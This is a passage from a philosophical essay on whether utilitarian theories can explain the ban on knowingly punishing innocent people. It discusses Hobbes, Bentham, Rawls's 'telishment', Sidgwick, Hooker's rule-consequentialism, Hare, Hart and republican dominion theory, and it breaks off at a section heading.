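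Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found that English and Chinese participants were both more willing to sacrifice someone by flipping a switch than by pushing him off a bridge. Both groups were also less likely to say they would make the sacrifice than to say it was morally acceptable. The same gap might appear in framing cases, where a student who says that the authorities did the right thing may be unwilling to fake the evidence himself.

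Foot's explanation of why framing is wrong, which relies on the difference between harming people and failing to help them, may also be less widely shared than she assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes research by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser in rural Mayan communities in Chiapas, Mexico, where people did not judge harmful actions to be worse than omissions that caused the same harm. Mayan people in a nearby town and Western internet users did judge the actions to be worse. The rural participants could still object to framing, but they might need a different reason from Foot's.

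In four studies with 1,116 participants, Conway, Lam and Gheorghiu (2024) varied the moral character of a person who could be sacrificed to save a group. Participants were less inclined to reject harming someone guilty than someone innocent. This fits the prediction that most people would not toss a coin between the murderer and the innocent prisoner, although participants were judging a sacrifice, not a punishment.

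These results do not show whether framing is wrong. If 90 per cent of people in every country approved of it, they could all be mistaken, and utilitarians can say the same about a majority that condemns it. But survey results do count against a philosopher whose only reason for believing that framing is unacceptable is that "we" all find it so.

How much they count depends on what kind of judgement the philosopher had in mind. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, distinguishes gut reactions from considered judgements, which people still hold after reflecting calmly and comparing them with their other beliefs. A questionnaire that students fill in once mostly measures gut reactions. To measure considered judgements, researchers could show people the best arguments on each side and ask them again a month later.

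Experiments could also test Kolber's claim that the intuition is a shortcut for dealing with uncertainty. Researchers could ask participants how likely they think the framing is to stay secret, regardless of what they read in the story. If participants who were certain it would stay secret were willing to frame the man, that would support Kolber's explanation. If they still objected, he would have to explain why they remained cautious when they saw no risk.

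## Whether a utilitarian would create an institution that punishes the innocent

Many utilitarians think that no sensible legislature would expect good results from giving sheriffs the power to frame innocent people, even if framing one man would stop a riot. The legislature would have to consider how all future sheriffs might use the power, not just what it would achieve in one case. If these utilitarians are right, a utilitarian state would ban punishing the innocent for much the same reason that it would ban drunk driving. Some drunk drivers get home safely, but permitting the practice would do more harm than good.

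### Hobbes's ban and the people outside it

Versions of this reasoning go back at least to Thomas Hobbes, whom Rawls counts among the classical utilitarians. In chapter 28 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that punishing an innocent subject, however lightly, breaks the law of nature. He gave three reasons. First, people who take revenge must look only to some future good, and punishing the innocent can do the commonwealth no good. Second, punishing the innocent is ungrateful, because subjects gave the sovereign power so that it would protect them as long as they obeyed. Third, it is inequitable, because it does not distribute justice equally.

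Of Hobbes's three reasons, only the claim about future good is directly about results, and he overstated it. Hanging an innocent man, as in Carritt's example, would do some good if it frightened real criminals. The other two reasons are harder to overturn, because a woman who has obeyed the law has kept her side of the bargain whether or not jailing her would reduce crime.

The ban is strict in some respects. Hobbes thought that hurting a prisoner before trial more than was needed to keep him in custody was against the law of nature. He also held that if a state harms a man for something he did before any law forbade it, the harm is an act of hostility, not punishment.

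But the ban protects only subjects. Hobbes thought a state may inflict any evil on an innocent foreigner if this benefits the commonwealth and breaks no earlier agreement. He also thought that a subject who deliberately denies the sovereign's authority becomes an enemy, and that the state may then take vengeance on his descendants, to "the third and fourth generation not yet in being". He admitted that these descendants are innocent of the rebellion.

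Brooks describes Hobbes as allowing the punishment of innocent people in emergencies that threaten the state. In this chapter, however, the exception depends on who the person is. A ruler can harm a rebel's grandson without showing that there is an emergency, and this does not break the ban because Hobbes does not call harm to enemies "punishment". With this exception, the ban covers far fewer people than the retributive prohibition does.

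Hobbes's reasons also give the victim little ground for complaint. Pomona College's *Hobbes on Punishing the Innocent* (2019) quotes an earlier passage of *Leviathan* about Uriah, the soldier whose death King David arranged in the Bible. Hobbes thought the killing broke the law of nature but "was not an injury to Uriah; but to God", because Uriah, as a subject, had authorised whatever his sovereign did. A retributivist would say that David wronged Uriah.

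### Bentham's avoidable and unavoidable punishment

Bentham stated a more general principle at the opening of Book IV of *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830). According to Sverdlik, in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (2025), Bentham wrote most of the underlying manuscripts between 1776 and 1778 and later gave them to his Swiss disciple Étienne Dumont, who published a French version in 1811. Richard Smith produced the English text in 1830, partly by translating Dumont's French. Smith said he had used the original manuscripts whenever he could, but most of the surviving ones are in Smith's handwriting, and Bentham, then 82, seems to have played no significant part. Any single phrase is therefore weak evidence of Bentham's views. The principle can be attributed to him more reliably, because it follows from the rest of his theory and because he told Dumont that he had not changed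 his mind about the basic principles of punishment.

Bentham distinguishes punishing someone when there has been no real offence, which he calls "groundless", from punishing the wrong person for a real offence. Carritt's hanged man is an example of the second, so his case does not mainly fall under Bentham's general rule against groundless punishment, which Brooks cites in Bentham's defence. Bentham says a legislator should never punish the wrong person when this is avoidable, but may do so when it is unavoidable.

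Bentham calls a punishment "unavoidable" when nobody can avoid it "without preponderant inconvenience", meaning that avoiding it would allow more evil than it prevented. As he points out, a legislator can always choose not to punish someone. Suppose that jailing an innocent woman would cause 10 units of suffering and sparing her would cause 12. Her punishment is then unavoidable in Bentham's sense. In such a case, he says, a legislator not only may but ought to punish her, and a utilitarian who denied this would come close to contradicting himself.

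Bentham calls punishment of the innocent "evil expended in waste" where it is avoidable. It does not reform, disable or deter anyone, and it would satisfy no victim in his right mind. He applies the same test to the guilty, whose suffering is also a waste if the state could avoid it without causing a greater evil. When someone objects that punishing the innocent violates a principle of justice, he replies that people continually allude to such principles but nobody can find one written down. That may be a fair reply to vague appeals to natural justice, but it fails against the ban on intentionally punishing the innocent, which can be stated in one sentence.

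Bentham thought that unavoidable cases would be rare. He held that, apart from the suffering any punishment causes the offender's family and friends, punishing the innocent is avoidable whenever officials can tell who is innocent. This view would protect the man the sheriff wants to frame. But Bentham's reason is that officials can then punish the guilty instead, as severely as they need to, and in Carritt's example they have not caught anyone guilty. Bentham seems to have overlooked cases in which officials know that someone is innocent but not who committed the crime. His general rule still applies to these cases, and a legislator who followed it would have to compare the evils.

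Bentham also could not stop the objection with a definition, as Quinton and Benn tried to do. He considers defining punishment to include only suffering that the punisher directly intends, but dismisses this as "a question of words". An evil is just as bad, and the reason to avoid it just as strong, whatever we call it.

### Rawls and telishment

Bentham's rule requires a comparison of evils but does not specify who should make it. Rawls thought this was the crucial question. His argument begins with the idea of a practice, an activity whose rules create the roles and moves within it, such as a trial, a parliament or a game. There may be good reasons to change the rules of baseball, but a batter who has had three strikes cannot demand a fourth because it would make this game more exciting. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise cannot excuse himself just by saying that breaking it was best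 on the whole, because part of the point of promising is to give up the right to decide in that way.

Legal punishment is also a practice. A legislator can ask whether having it benefits society, but a judge has to ask whether the defendant broke the law. Rawls includes the judge's question in his definition of punishment. A person is punished when recognised authorities take away some of his normal rights as a citizen because a court has found, by due process, that he broke a law. The law must have existed when he acted, and must have clearly specified the offence and the penalty. A utilitarian then has to ask whether there could be a good case for an institution that lacks one of these features.

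Carritt wrote that, for a utilitarian, "we" would be justified in hanging the innocent man. Rawls asks who "we" are, and whether the judge, the legislature or a group of private citizens would decide. The institution's rules have to settle this before a utilitarian can work out whether the institution would be a good one.

Rawls imagines an institution that punishes the innocent and calls it "telishment". Its officials may arrange a trial to condemn an innocent man whenever they think doing so would be best for society, but only during a wave of crimes similar to the one they charge him with. The officials are senior judges, who consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature.

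Rawls asks who would check these officials, how anyone could tell whether they had acted within their authority, and how the state could limit the dangers of systematic deception. He also doubts that the rules could avoid letting them telish anyone they liked. The public would suffer too, because people who heard of a conviction would not know whether the man was guilty, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether they might be next.

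Rawls also compares punishment to prices. Punishment gives people a motive to avoid crime by attaching a known penalty to it, as a price attaches a known cost to a purchase. An institution that punishes the innocent is likely to be about as useful as a shop where prices change at random every day and customers learn the price of something only after agreeing to buy it.

The comparison fits a state that punishes people more or less at random better than it fits telishment. If a country of sixty million people telished two of them a year, the expected punishment for burglary or for staying at home would hardly change. Rawls's case rests mainly on the hazards, which get worse as the practice continues. If each telishment has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, a sheriff might accept that risk once. But after twenty telishments, the chance that at least one has been exposed is about 64 per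 cent, if the risks are independent, and the first exposure would give people a reason to doubt every other conviction. A utilitarian who thinks about institutions therefore has much better grounds for a ban than one who considers only a single decision by the sheriff.

Even so, Rawls concludes only that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely". His argument can't support a stronger conclusion, because the hazards depend on how officials and the public behave. A legislature might try to reduce them by requiring a unanimous panel of judges, having retired judges review each case in secret, and allowing only one telishment every ten years. Rawls would no doubt have said this was still a terrible idea, and perhaps it is. But a utilitarian has to examine each new design, whereas a retributivist can reject them all because each involves condemning someone whom the officials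 know to be innocent.

Rawls also allows for emergencies. In discussing promises, he says that utilitarians would want every practice to allow the defence that following its rules would have had "extremely severe" consequences. If this applies to punishment, a sheriff could use the defence when he had prevented a massacre, but not when he had saved an expected fifth of a life. As long as telishment remained dangerous, Rawls's ban would then be about as firm as that of a retributivist who accepts exceptions for catastrophes. If officials found a safe way to practise telishment, the utilitarian would have a reason to change the rules for ordinary cases too, but the retributivist would not.

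### Harming innocent people without lying

Telishment is risky largely because it depends on a lie. Byas argues in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* (forthcoming) that a legislature can also harm innocent people openly. He criticizes any theory that, like Rawls's, has legislators consider consequences and judges consider guilt. In one of his examples, vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature makes blasphemy a crime. The police cannot stop them, but a law enforced mostly by fines would satisfy enough of them to remove the threat.

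A utilitarian legislator apparently should vote for this law. Judges would then fine only people who had broken it, so everyone would be doing the job Rawls assigns them. But if blasphemy laws are unjust, as Byas assumes, the people fined would have done nothing wrong. The example also undermines Rawls's claim that the laws a utilitarian would approve forbid only acts that would spread terror and alarm if tolerated, because the terror here comes from the vigilantes. The legislator could reply that giving in would encourage more threats, but Byas points out that the sheriff could say the same about the mob.

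A citizen can avoid the fine for blasphemy by keeping quiet about religion, but the man whom the sheriff frames could have done nothing to escape punishment. Byas answers that the legislature might apply its law to past acts, so that nobody had fair warning. That would no longer be punishment as Rawls defines it, and a utilitarian would have to consider how people would live under a government that did this. Fair warning therefore gives Rawls a partial defence, although the blasphemer is still guilty only of breaking a bad law.

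Byas also discusses Smilansky's 1990 argument that utilitarians might have to relax standards of evidence if doing so prevented enough crime, because an innocent person may be much more likely to become a victim of crime than to be wrongly convicted. The government could do this openly and publish the figures. This would not violate the ban on intentionally punishing the innocent, since no official would know which prisoners were innocent. But utilitarians, who give no extra weight to injustices the state commits, are likely to accept more wrongful convictions than retributivists would.

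### Did Bentham rule out deceiving the public?

Many defenders of Bentham think the charge is unfair to him. In *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent* (1997), Frederick Rosen traces it to the British Idealists, a group of nineteenth-century philosophers influenced by Hegel. One of them, F. H. Bradley, told of a sportsman who thrashed his dogs before each day's hunting, when they had not yet done anything wrong. Bradley called this "good utilitarian punishment". Rosen replies that deterrence was only one element of utilitarian theory. He also quotes William Paley, an eighteenth-century utilitarian who wanted courts to worry less about acquitting the innocent and more about convicting the guilty. Even Paley denied that anyone should knowingly sacrifice an innocent person, and wrote that "no end of punishment can ever require that".

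The American legal scholars Guyora Binder and Nicholas Smith give the fullest defence of utilitarianism against this charge. In *Framed* (2000), they observe that critics do not quote any early utilitarian who recommended framing people or deceiving the public, but say that these policies follow from the principle of utility. Binder and Smith think this misunderstands the principle's purpose. According to them, Bentham assumed that private individuals would pursue their own interests and were not competent to judge the public good, so he had little reason to tell them to maximise everyone's happiness. He meant utility to be a standard for public decisions, which legislators would debate openly and judges and other officials would carry out under strict rules.

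On this interpretation, a sheriff cannot appeal to utility to justify framing someone. He has no authority to decide what the public good requires, and he must hide both his decision and his reasons from the people who are supposed to scrutinise them. According to *Framed*, Bentham identified utility with "security of expectations and the rule of law". Secrecy would also make it harder to know whether framing worked. If a committee of officials believes its secret convictions prevent murders, nobody outside it can check the figures.

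Binder and Smith are right that a reader of Bentham would not conclude that he favoured framing innocent people. In Book IV, Bentham calls the extent to which English law punished the wrong people "deplorable". But he also says that a legislator ought to punish innocent people when avoiding it would do more harm, and that an appeal to justice is no objection. He therefore draws the same inference from the principle of utility as the critics do, though in general terms and without mentioning a frame-up.

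There is also some evidence that Bentham did not mind if the public had false beliefs about punishment. He wanted punishments to have "exemplarity", and Sverdlik explains that an exemplary punishment looks more painful to observers than it really is. A solemn ceremony, for instance, might make a short sentence seem terrible. The reasoning is humane, because only the pain that people imagine deters them, while the real pain is a harm. But the same reasoning would support sending the rapist to a tropical island and filming him in prison clothes. Something similar applies to guilt, since a punishment frightens people if the person punished appears guilty, whether or not he is. Binder and Smith could fairly reply that staging a punishment impressively is very different from fabricating evidence. Still, since Bentham wanted punishments to look worse than they were, he cannot have objected to every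 false impression that officials might create.

Binder and Smith regard the use of utilitarianism to guide individual conduct as a modern innovation. If so, their defence works for Bentham but not for Smart, who held the modern view and admitted that it could justify punishing the innocent. Binder (2002), in *Punishment Theory*, adds that if utilitarians must answer for framing the innocent, retributivists should have to answer for lynching the guilty. A mob that hangs a real murderer may give him what he deserves, but retributivists can say that only a lawful authority may punish, and Binder thinks utilitarians are entitled to say the same. This is a good reply when the sheriff acts illegally, but it does not help with telishment, because the judges who telish someone would have lawful authority to do it.

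Bentham's theory may contain something stronger than a preference for openness. Late in life he stopped describing his principle as the greatest happiness "of the greatest number" because, according to Rosen's *Individual Sacrifice and the Greatest Happiness*, he feared that the phrase might seem to let a majority oppress a minority. Hanafy (2021), in *Bentham*, describes his example. In a community of 4,001 equally happy people, 2,001 enslave the other 2,000 and take everything they have. Bentham said that the result would be a loss, because people can feel more unhappiness than happiness. As Hanafy notes, this argument does not help if the community sacrifices only one person for the benefit of the other 4,000.

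Hanafy therefore relies on Bentham's view that each person's happiness has equal value. She argues that a state that punishes someone who has hurt nobody fails to treat that person's pursuit of happiness as equal to other people's. But if rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge executes one innocent man, each hostage's happiness has the same value as his, and the hostages outnumber him. To explain why the judge must refuse, Hanafy needs to say that it is worse for a state to inflict suffering than to fail to prevent it. That may well be true, but it is a constraint that does not follow from counting everyone equally.

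### Acts that must stay secret

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who gave utilitarianism its most careful classical statement, thought that an act might be right if the agent can keep it secret and wrong if he cannot. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he points out that an army marching over a bridge may break it, although a single traveller would do no damage. Similarly, a rule may be valuable because most people follow it, yet one person may do more good by breaking it, provided few others do the same. Sidgwick saw that it would be dangerous for people to believe that secrecy can make an act right, and concluded that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

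The argument from institutions has difficulty with individual cases. Even if a utilitarian legislature rejected telishment, banned all punishment of the innocent and appointed judges who would never consider it, a sheriff who secretly and successfully broke the ban once might still have done the right thing by utilitarian standards. Sidgwick thought such cases would be very rare, because a conscientious person could hardly ever be sure that breaking a useful rule would do no harm. He added that they would disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians, where a sheriff would have to assume that other sheriffs were reasoning exactly as he was.

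Sidgwick's discussion of rebellion shows that an institution, and not just a lone sheriff, might depend on people believing something false. Most people, he says, think that rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, but also that the state should always resist it and, if it fails, severely punish at least the leaders, since otherwise people would rebel without good reason. Sidgwick thinks that this policy needs the support of a public that regards the rebels as wicked and not merely as mistaken about their chances. If he is right, a utilitarian might want the state to punish the leader of a justified rebellion, who broke the law but is morally innocent, and want the public to think that she deserved it.

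Bernard Williams called this kind of thinking "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick and argue that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. This is not contradictory. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020), Cholbi calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it. Such a theory could still be true, just as it might be true that a nervous patient will recover faster if he does not know the odds.

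Brad Hooker replied to De Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He thinks moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying their behaviour to one another. No rule permitting secret frame-ups could meet this requirement. Hooker also points out an odd result of the standard view that each act is right if it has the best effects. Because blaming and punishing are acts too, a court might be right to imprison the sheriff for framing someone even though the sheriff was right to do it. The court would then be punishing a second person who, by the utilitarian's own standards, had done nothing wrong.

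A consequentialist may have trouble accepting Hooker's requirement that moral rules be public. If the reason for openness is that it usually has good effects, secrecy may sometimes have better ones. If moral rules must be public whatever the effects, then effects are not all that matters. The requirement also leaves some victims unprotected. Suppose that a country debates telishment for a year and approves it in a referendum because voters judge that it will make them safer, though everyone knows that a few future convicts will be innocent. Officials then choose a man who voted for the policy and convict him of a murder that they know he did not commit. Retributivists would still say that the officials wronged him, because neither his vote nor anyone else's made him guilty.

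## Consequentialist theories that build the prohibition in

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, “Two Concepts of Rules”* points out that three claims about punishment cannot all be true: the state ought to maximise welfare, it ought never to punish a person it knows to be innocent, and maximising welfare will sometimes require punishing such a person. Smart gave up the second claim, and Rawls thought the third was very unlikely to be true of an institution. Other philosophers have changed the first by judging something other than single acts by its results, limiting the pursuit of good results, or aiming at something besides welfare.

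One case makes these theories easier to compare. A crowd will kill five people in a poor district tonight unless a magistrate convicts somebody of a murder. The only person he can convict is a man he knows to be innocent, and the penalty is death. The conviction would satisfy the crowd, and nobody would ever discover the truth.

### Rule-consequentialism

Rule-consequentialists use effects to choose rules and then use the rules to judge acts. Richard Brandt developed the theory from the 1950s onwards, and Brad Hooker is its best-known recent defender. In the version that Lawlor (2004) quotes in *Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem*, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it, where value means well-being, with some priority to the worst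 off. Rawls applied similar reasoning only to practices such as punishment and promising, whereas Hooker's theory covers every act, including a private citizen's giving false evidence.

Critics used to argue that such a theory collapses into act-consequentialism, which judges each act by its own effects. If framing someone would do good in one situation, a rule against framing people seems better with an exception for that situation. A code with an exception for every such situation permits exactly what act-consequentialism permits.

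Hooker replies that long lists of exceptions take a lot of effort to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, which he wrote, gives an example in which a simple code has a value of *n* once people accept it, and teaching it subtracts 1. A complicated code has a value of *n* + 5, but teaching it subtracts 7. The simple code is therefore better, with a net value of *n* − 1 rather than *n* − 2. Exceptions also tempt people to believe that one applies whenever breaking the rule would suit them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World* reports that Hooker asks how much we would trust others if we knew they accepted rules with so many qualifications.

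This reply works, but it invites the opposite complaint. If the code sometimes forbids the act with the best results, a theory based on the value of good results seems to prevent them. Hooker answers that the theory claims only that effects determine which rules are best and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim requires anyone to maximise the good. He concedes that this defence is less secure for someone who starts from the idea that good results are what matter. His own argument for the theory is that it gives the best impartial justification for rules that already seem right to us. That makes his position coherent, but it also means that our conviction that framing is wrong is part of the evidence for the theory.

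The rule in the code that matters most for the magistrate requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. Unlike Smart's theory, this rule does not allow him to frame someone for a small gain. It is unclear whether it allows him to frame someone to save five people. Hooker accepts that "disaster" is vague, and its meaning may depend on which rule a person would have to break. For example, preventing five deaths would surely justify a lie but may not justify hanging an innocent man.

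Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses a more exact proposal by Leonard Kahn. Roughly, a situation is a disaster if letting everyone break the rule in such situations, when nothing else would help, does more good than forbidding it. Suppose that over a century, framing one person would save 100 lives in one emergency and five lives in each of ten others. If the code makes an exception only for the big emergency, officials save a net 99 lives there but also frame two people by mistake when nothing was at stake, for a total gain of 97. A wider exception that covers the smaller emergencies saves a net 40 more lives, but it is easier to abuse, and officials frame 60 people by mistake instead of two. The total gain falls to 79, so the narrower exception is better and the magistrate must let the crowd attack.

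This is an advantage over threshold deontology, whose defenders struggle to explain why the threshold falls where it does. But the ban then holds only while the figures support it. If better training reduced the mistaken frame-ups under the wider exception from 60 to 20, the total gain would be 119, and the best code would require the magistrate to frame the man.

The code may also protect some people better than others. Lawlor considers a lottery that takes one eye from each loser and gives it to a blind person. A rule-consequentialist can object that the lottery would make everyone with two good eyes anxious. Lawlor replies that the state could choose a small group of donors in advance, or even breed them, so that everyone else felt safe. Giving priority to the worst off might not help the donors, because blind people could still be worse off than the donors. Similarly, a code could let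 magistrates frame only members of a small, unpopular group. Teaching such a rule might do great damage in other ways, but the group's safety would then depend on the size of that damage.

Hooker guards against one kind of prejudice. He assesses codes by imagining that we teach them to children who have not yet learned any morality, so the difficulty of re-educating bigoted adults does not count. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that the theory should endorse the same code for Mississippi in the 1960s as for Michigan. So the ban on framing outsiders is no weaker in a town whose adults have always blamed outsiders for its crimes.

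The theory is weakest at explaining why framing is wrong. Hooker told Lawlor that many people would find it "inherently counter-intuitive" even to run a cost-benefit analysis on a rule about redistributing body parts, whatever the result. People may feel the same about calculating how many mistaken frame-ups a rule would cause before deciding whether the magistrate may hang an innocent man.

### Hare's two levels

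Hare kept the utilitarian standard for acts but thought people should rarely use it to make decisions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished intuitive thinking, in which we apply simple principles we have learned to feel strongly about, from critical thinking, in which we choose those principles by their effects. Someone designing a course for new magistrates would need to use critical thinking, and might well conclude that the course should teach them never even to consider framing anyone.

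Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why nearly all consequentialists agree that people should usually follow rules. Someone making a decision may not know all the options, their possible results, or how good, bad or likely those results are. Finding out takes time, and people tend to underestimate the harm their choices do to others. We would also have to spend a great deal on protecting ourselves if others attacked or robbed us whenever they calculated that doing so was for the best.

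Hooker compares two ways of making 1,000 decisions. One produces 990 acts that are the best possible and 10 that are disastrous. The other produces acts that all fall slightly short of the best, but it may well have better results overall. Likewise, a magistrate who refuses to frame anyone could do more good over a career than a colleague who calculates the consequences in each case, even if his refusal occasionally lets a riot go ahead.

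Hare's magistrate therefore turns the crowd away, but by the utilitarian standard he has done the wrong thing, because hanging the man would have saved four lives on balance. Card (2007) notes in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that an official with the best character in consequentialist terms may be unable to knowingly cause an innocent person's death, even in the rare case where doing so would be best. Utilitarians can praise such an official and the people who trained him, but they must still say that he ought to have framed the man. Hooker does not have to say this, provided the best code forbids the frame-up.

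The magistrate could hold the ban very firmly, perhaps more firmly than a retributivist does, but the person who designs his training holds it less firmly. She has to decide whether to teach an absolute ban or one with an exception for disasters. Hooker thinks the best way of making decisions would include that exception. There is a case for teaching an absolute ban to people who have the power to condemn others and will come under pressure to use it. But if evidence showed that magistrates could handle the exception safely, she would have to teach it instead.

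If the magistrate also read Hare, he would learn that he feels horror at framing an innocent person because this feeling has good results in most cases. He might then notice that his own case is different. He could still distrust his judgement, and would often be wise to, but if he became certain that the frame-up would work, Hare's theory would give him no further reason to trust his horror.

The usual complaint that a ban like this rests on the wrong reason is only partly fair to Hare. His magistrate refuses to frame an innocent man because it would be unjust to him, but the magistrate's teacher instilled this belief because magistrates who hold it do more good.

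### Hart's fairness

Hart treated the ban as a separate principle of justice that limits the pursuit of good effects, and did not try to derive it from them. Every aim brings some limits with it. Someone who punishes to deter, for example, has no reason to impose a punishment that deters nobody. But Hart's limit applies even when punishing an innocent person would deter.

Hart explained the limit by the value of choice. If the state punishes only people who were able to obey the law and had a fair chance to do so, everyone can plan their lives knowing that they will stay out of prison if they obey. The man facing the crowd obeyed the law, but the magistrate would hang him anyway. This explanation does not depend on believing that murderers deserve to suffer, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a doubt about whether limits like Hart's can be justified without appealing to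 desert.

Some critics call this kind of theory ad hoc, which seems unfair because people often pursue an aim within limits that do not come from the aim itself. A newspaper exists to inform its readers, but its reporters may not burgle houses to get stories, even when doing so would serve that aim well.

Hart's magistrate refuses to hang the man to save five people, though Hart thought a sufficiently extreme emergency could override the limit. This ban is about as firm as a retributivist's ban that allows exceptions for catastrophes, and it rests on what the magistrate would do to the man. It also protects a shopkeeper who sold beer to a teenager with an expertly forged passport, because the shopkeeper had no fair chance to avoid the offence. Hart's theory is therefore, as he acknowledged, consequentialist about why we should have prisons but not about whom we may put in them.

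Hart's principle of fair opportunity does not protect everyone, however. A woman who illegally hides a refugee could have obeyed the law by leaving him in the street. If a legislature criminalizes something harmless or admirable and gives everybody fair warning, the courts can convict people who do it without depriving them of any choice that the principle protects.

### The crowd outside the legislature

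Byas uses this gap to argue against theories on which legislators should pursue good consequences and judges should punish only the guilty. Matthew Altman, who defended such a theory in 2021, justifies the division on practical grounds, arguing that legislatures are better placed to judge the wide effects of a policy and courts are better placed to find out what a particular person did. Byas thinks a crowd can make its threat to the legislature instead, as in his example of vigilantes who will attack blasphemers unless blasphemy becomes a crime.

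In another of his cases, the party in power has an excellent penal policy, but the opposition wants to criminalise harmless conduct and introduce brutal punishments. Reliable polls show that the governing party will win the next election only if it introduces some of those punishments itself. Legislators who look only at consequences ought to introduce them, inflicting, say, permanent solitary confinement on some burglars to spare a larger number of people something worse.

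Byas argues that the legislators' compromise shares the three features that people find perverse about framing an innocent man. The legislators sacrifice some people to protect others. They let the demands of unreasonable people decide what is right. And they use the law against its purpose, which in their theory is to protect the public. A utilitarian magistrate could also offer any excuse they give, such as that the compromise is not so terrible. Byas concludes that a mixed theory has no advantage over plain consequentialism on this point.

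Byas imagines a case that involves no threat, in which people wrongly believe that a legitimate kind of business is a front for organised crime. When one opens, people assume the authorities tolerate crime, so more of them commit it. A legislature that considered only effects would have a reason to ban the business even if it knew the belief was false.

A defender can again point out that people can avoid punishment under these laws by obeying them, whereas the man facing the crowd has no way to avoid it. Byas replies that a legislature could make its law retroactive, but this reply would not work against Hart. Hart separated two questions, not two groups of officials, so his principle of fair opportunity can forbid a legislature to punish acts that were legal when committed, just as it forbids a magistrate to frame someone.

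The best general reply is to let desert or forfeiture limit the legislature as well. Legislators could then pursue good effects only by criminalising conduct for which people already deserve punishment, or by which they forfeit their right not to be punished. The peaceful blasphemer deserves no punishment, so the vigilantes' threat could not justify fining him. Altman briefly endorses something similar when he calls himself a negative retributivist and his judges positive retributivists.

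Byas accepts that this might solve the problem but has two doubts. One is that the legislature would have to know what people deserve before it had written any laws. Many philosophers adopt mixed theories because they doubt that anybody can measure desert, so they cannot then rely on such measurements. Byas's doubt is serious when the aim is to rule out brutal sentences for burglars, because the legislators need some idea of how much a burglar deserves. It is much weaker in the blasphemy case, because they need no scale of penalties to see that someone who has done nothing wrong deserves no punishment.

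He also questions whether the mixed theory would still differ from retributivism, since desert or forfeiture would now explain why punishment is permissible at all. The two would still differ, because only a positive retributivist has a reason to imprison a burglar when this does nobody any good. But the mixed theory would now rely on a non-consequentialist principle to protect innocent people from the legislature.

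### Freedom from domination

The criminologist John Braithwaite and the philosopher Philip Pettit tried to protect the innocent by changing the aim of criminal justice. In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), they argued that it should promote "dominion". In *Republican Criminology and Victim Advocacy* (1994), they explain that a person has dominion when nobody has arbitrary power to interfere in her life and public safeguards visibly guarantee this. Someone can lack dominion without suffering any interference. A kind master may never whip his slave, but the slave still lacks dominion because the master could whip him whenever he liked.

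The theory is consequentialist because it requires the state to design its institutions so that people enjoy as much dominion as possible overall. Braithwaite and Pettit think it nevertheless rules out framing an innocent person to avoid a riot. If people even suspected that officials might do this, they would lose the visible assurance that nobody had arbitrary power over them. Framing therefore damages the dominion that the system is supposed to promote. In an ordinary utilitarian calculation, by contrast, public fear is one harm among many.

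Complete secrecy is less of a problem for this theory than for Hare's or Bentham's. A magistrate who could frame people with impunity would deprive everyone of dominion even if nobody suspected it, just as the kind master does. This is a strong reason to create juries, appeals and open records that make frame-ups impossible. It gives less guidance to a magistrate who already has the power, since he would still have it if he refused to use it. The five people in the district are at the mercy of the crowd, so hanging one man might leave more dominion than refusing would. Braithwaite and Pettit answer that their aim governs the design of the system and does not permit individual officials to bend its rules. That may be a sensible way to run a court, but they have to defend it by its effects, as Rawls did.

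The American scholars Scheingold, Olson and Pershing doubted that average citizens worry about arbitrary power when the state uses it against pariahs. Braithwaite and Pettit accept that this may be true of most white adults in Australia. But they reply that many young people and black Australians felt acutely insecure about criminal justice powers, as gay Australians had until shortly before, and German and Japanese Australians had during the war. These examples show that more people fear arbitrary power than a member of the majority might suppose. They also suggest that the majority can feel secure while officials abuse that power against others.

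Ashworth and von Hirsch (1993), in *Desert and the Three Rs*, object that maximising dominion does not produce adequate limits of fairness, because potential victims are likely to outnumber offenders. For example, if harsher sentences took 50 units of dominion from each of 1,000 offenders and gave an extra 0.1 to each of a million other citizens, total dominion would rise by 50,000 units. They add that the theory might justify such sentences even if they only made people feel safer, since a sense of security is part of dominion.

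Their objection is mostly about excessive punishment of the guilty. They concede that lower standards of proof might frighten ordinary citizens, who could imagine being wrongly convicted. But the calculation would be the same if officials punished innocent members of a group that most citizens did not belong to.

Pettit and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Three Rs of Republican Sentencing*, reply that dominion requires that people would be secure in any position they occupy or "could realistically occupy", including that of a convict, however unlikely they are to be convicted. Similarly, a benign dictator takes away his subjects' freedom even if he will almost certainly leave them alone. If courts had unlimited power over convicts, nobody would have full dominion, so we cannot just weigh small gains for the majority against large losses for the few.

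This is a good reply to Ashworth and von Hirsch, and it rules out any general policy of framing people like the man facing the crowd, since almost anyone could be in his place. It works less well if the state limits its power to punish the innocent to groups that most people could never realistically join. A woman without a brother will never be a deserter's sister, so a law that let officials jail deserters' sisters would not put her at anyone's mercy. Braithwaite and Pettit could still condemn the law for destroying the sisters' dominion, but they would have to weigh that against whatever dominion the law protected.

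Dominion explains why framing is wrong better than anything in Bentham, though. On this account, the magistrate treats the man as a master treats a slave, which is at least a fact about what the magistrate does to him.

### Counting injustice as a bad result

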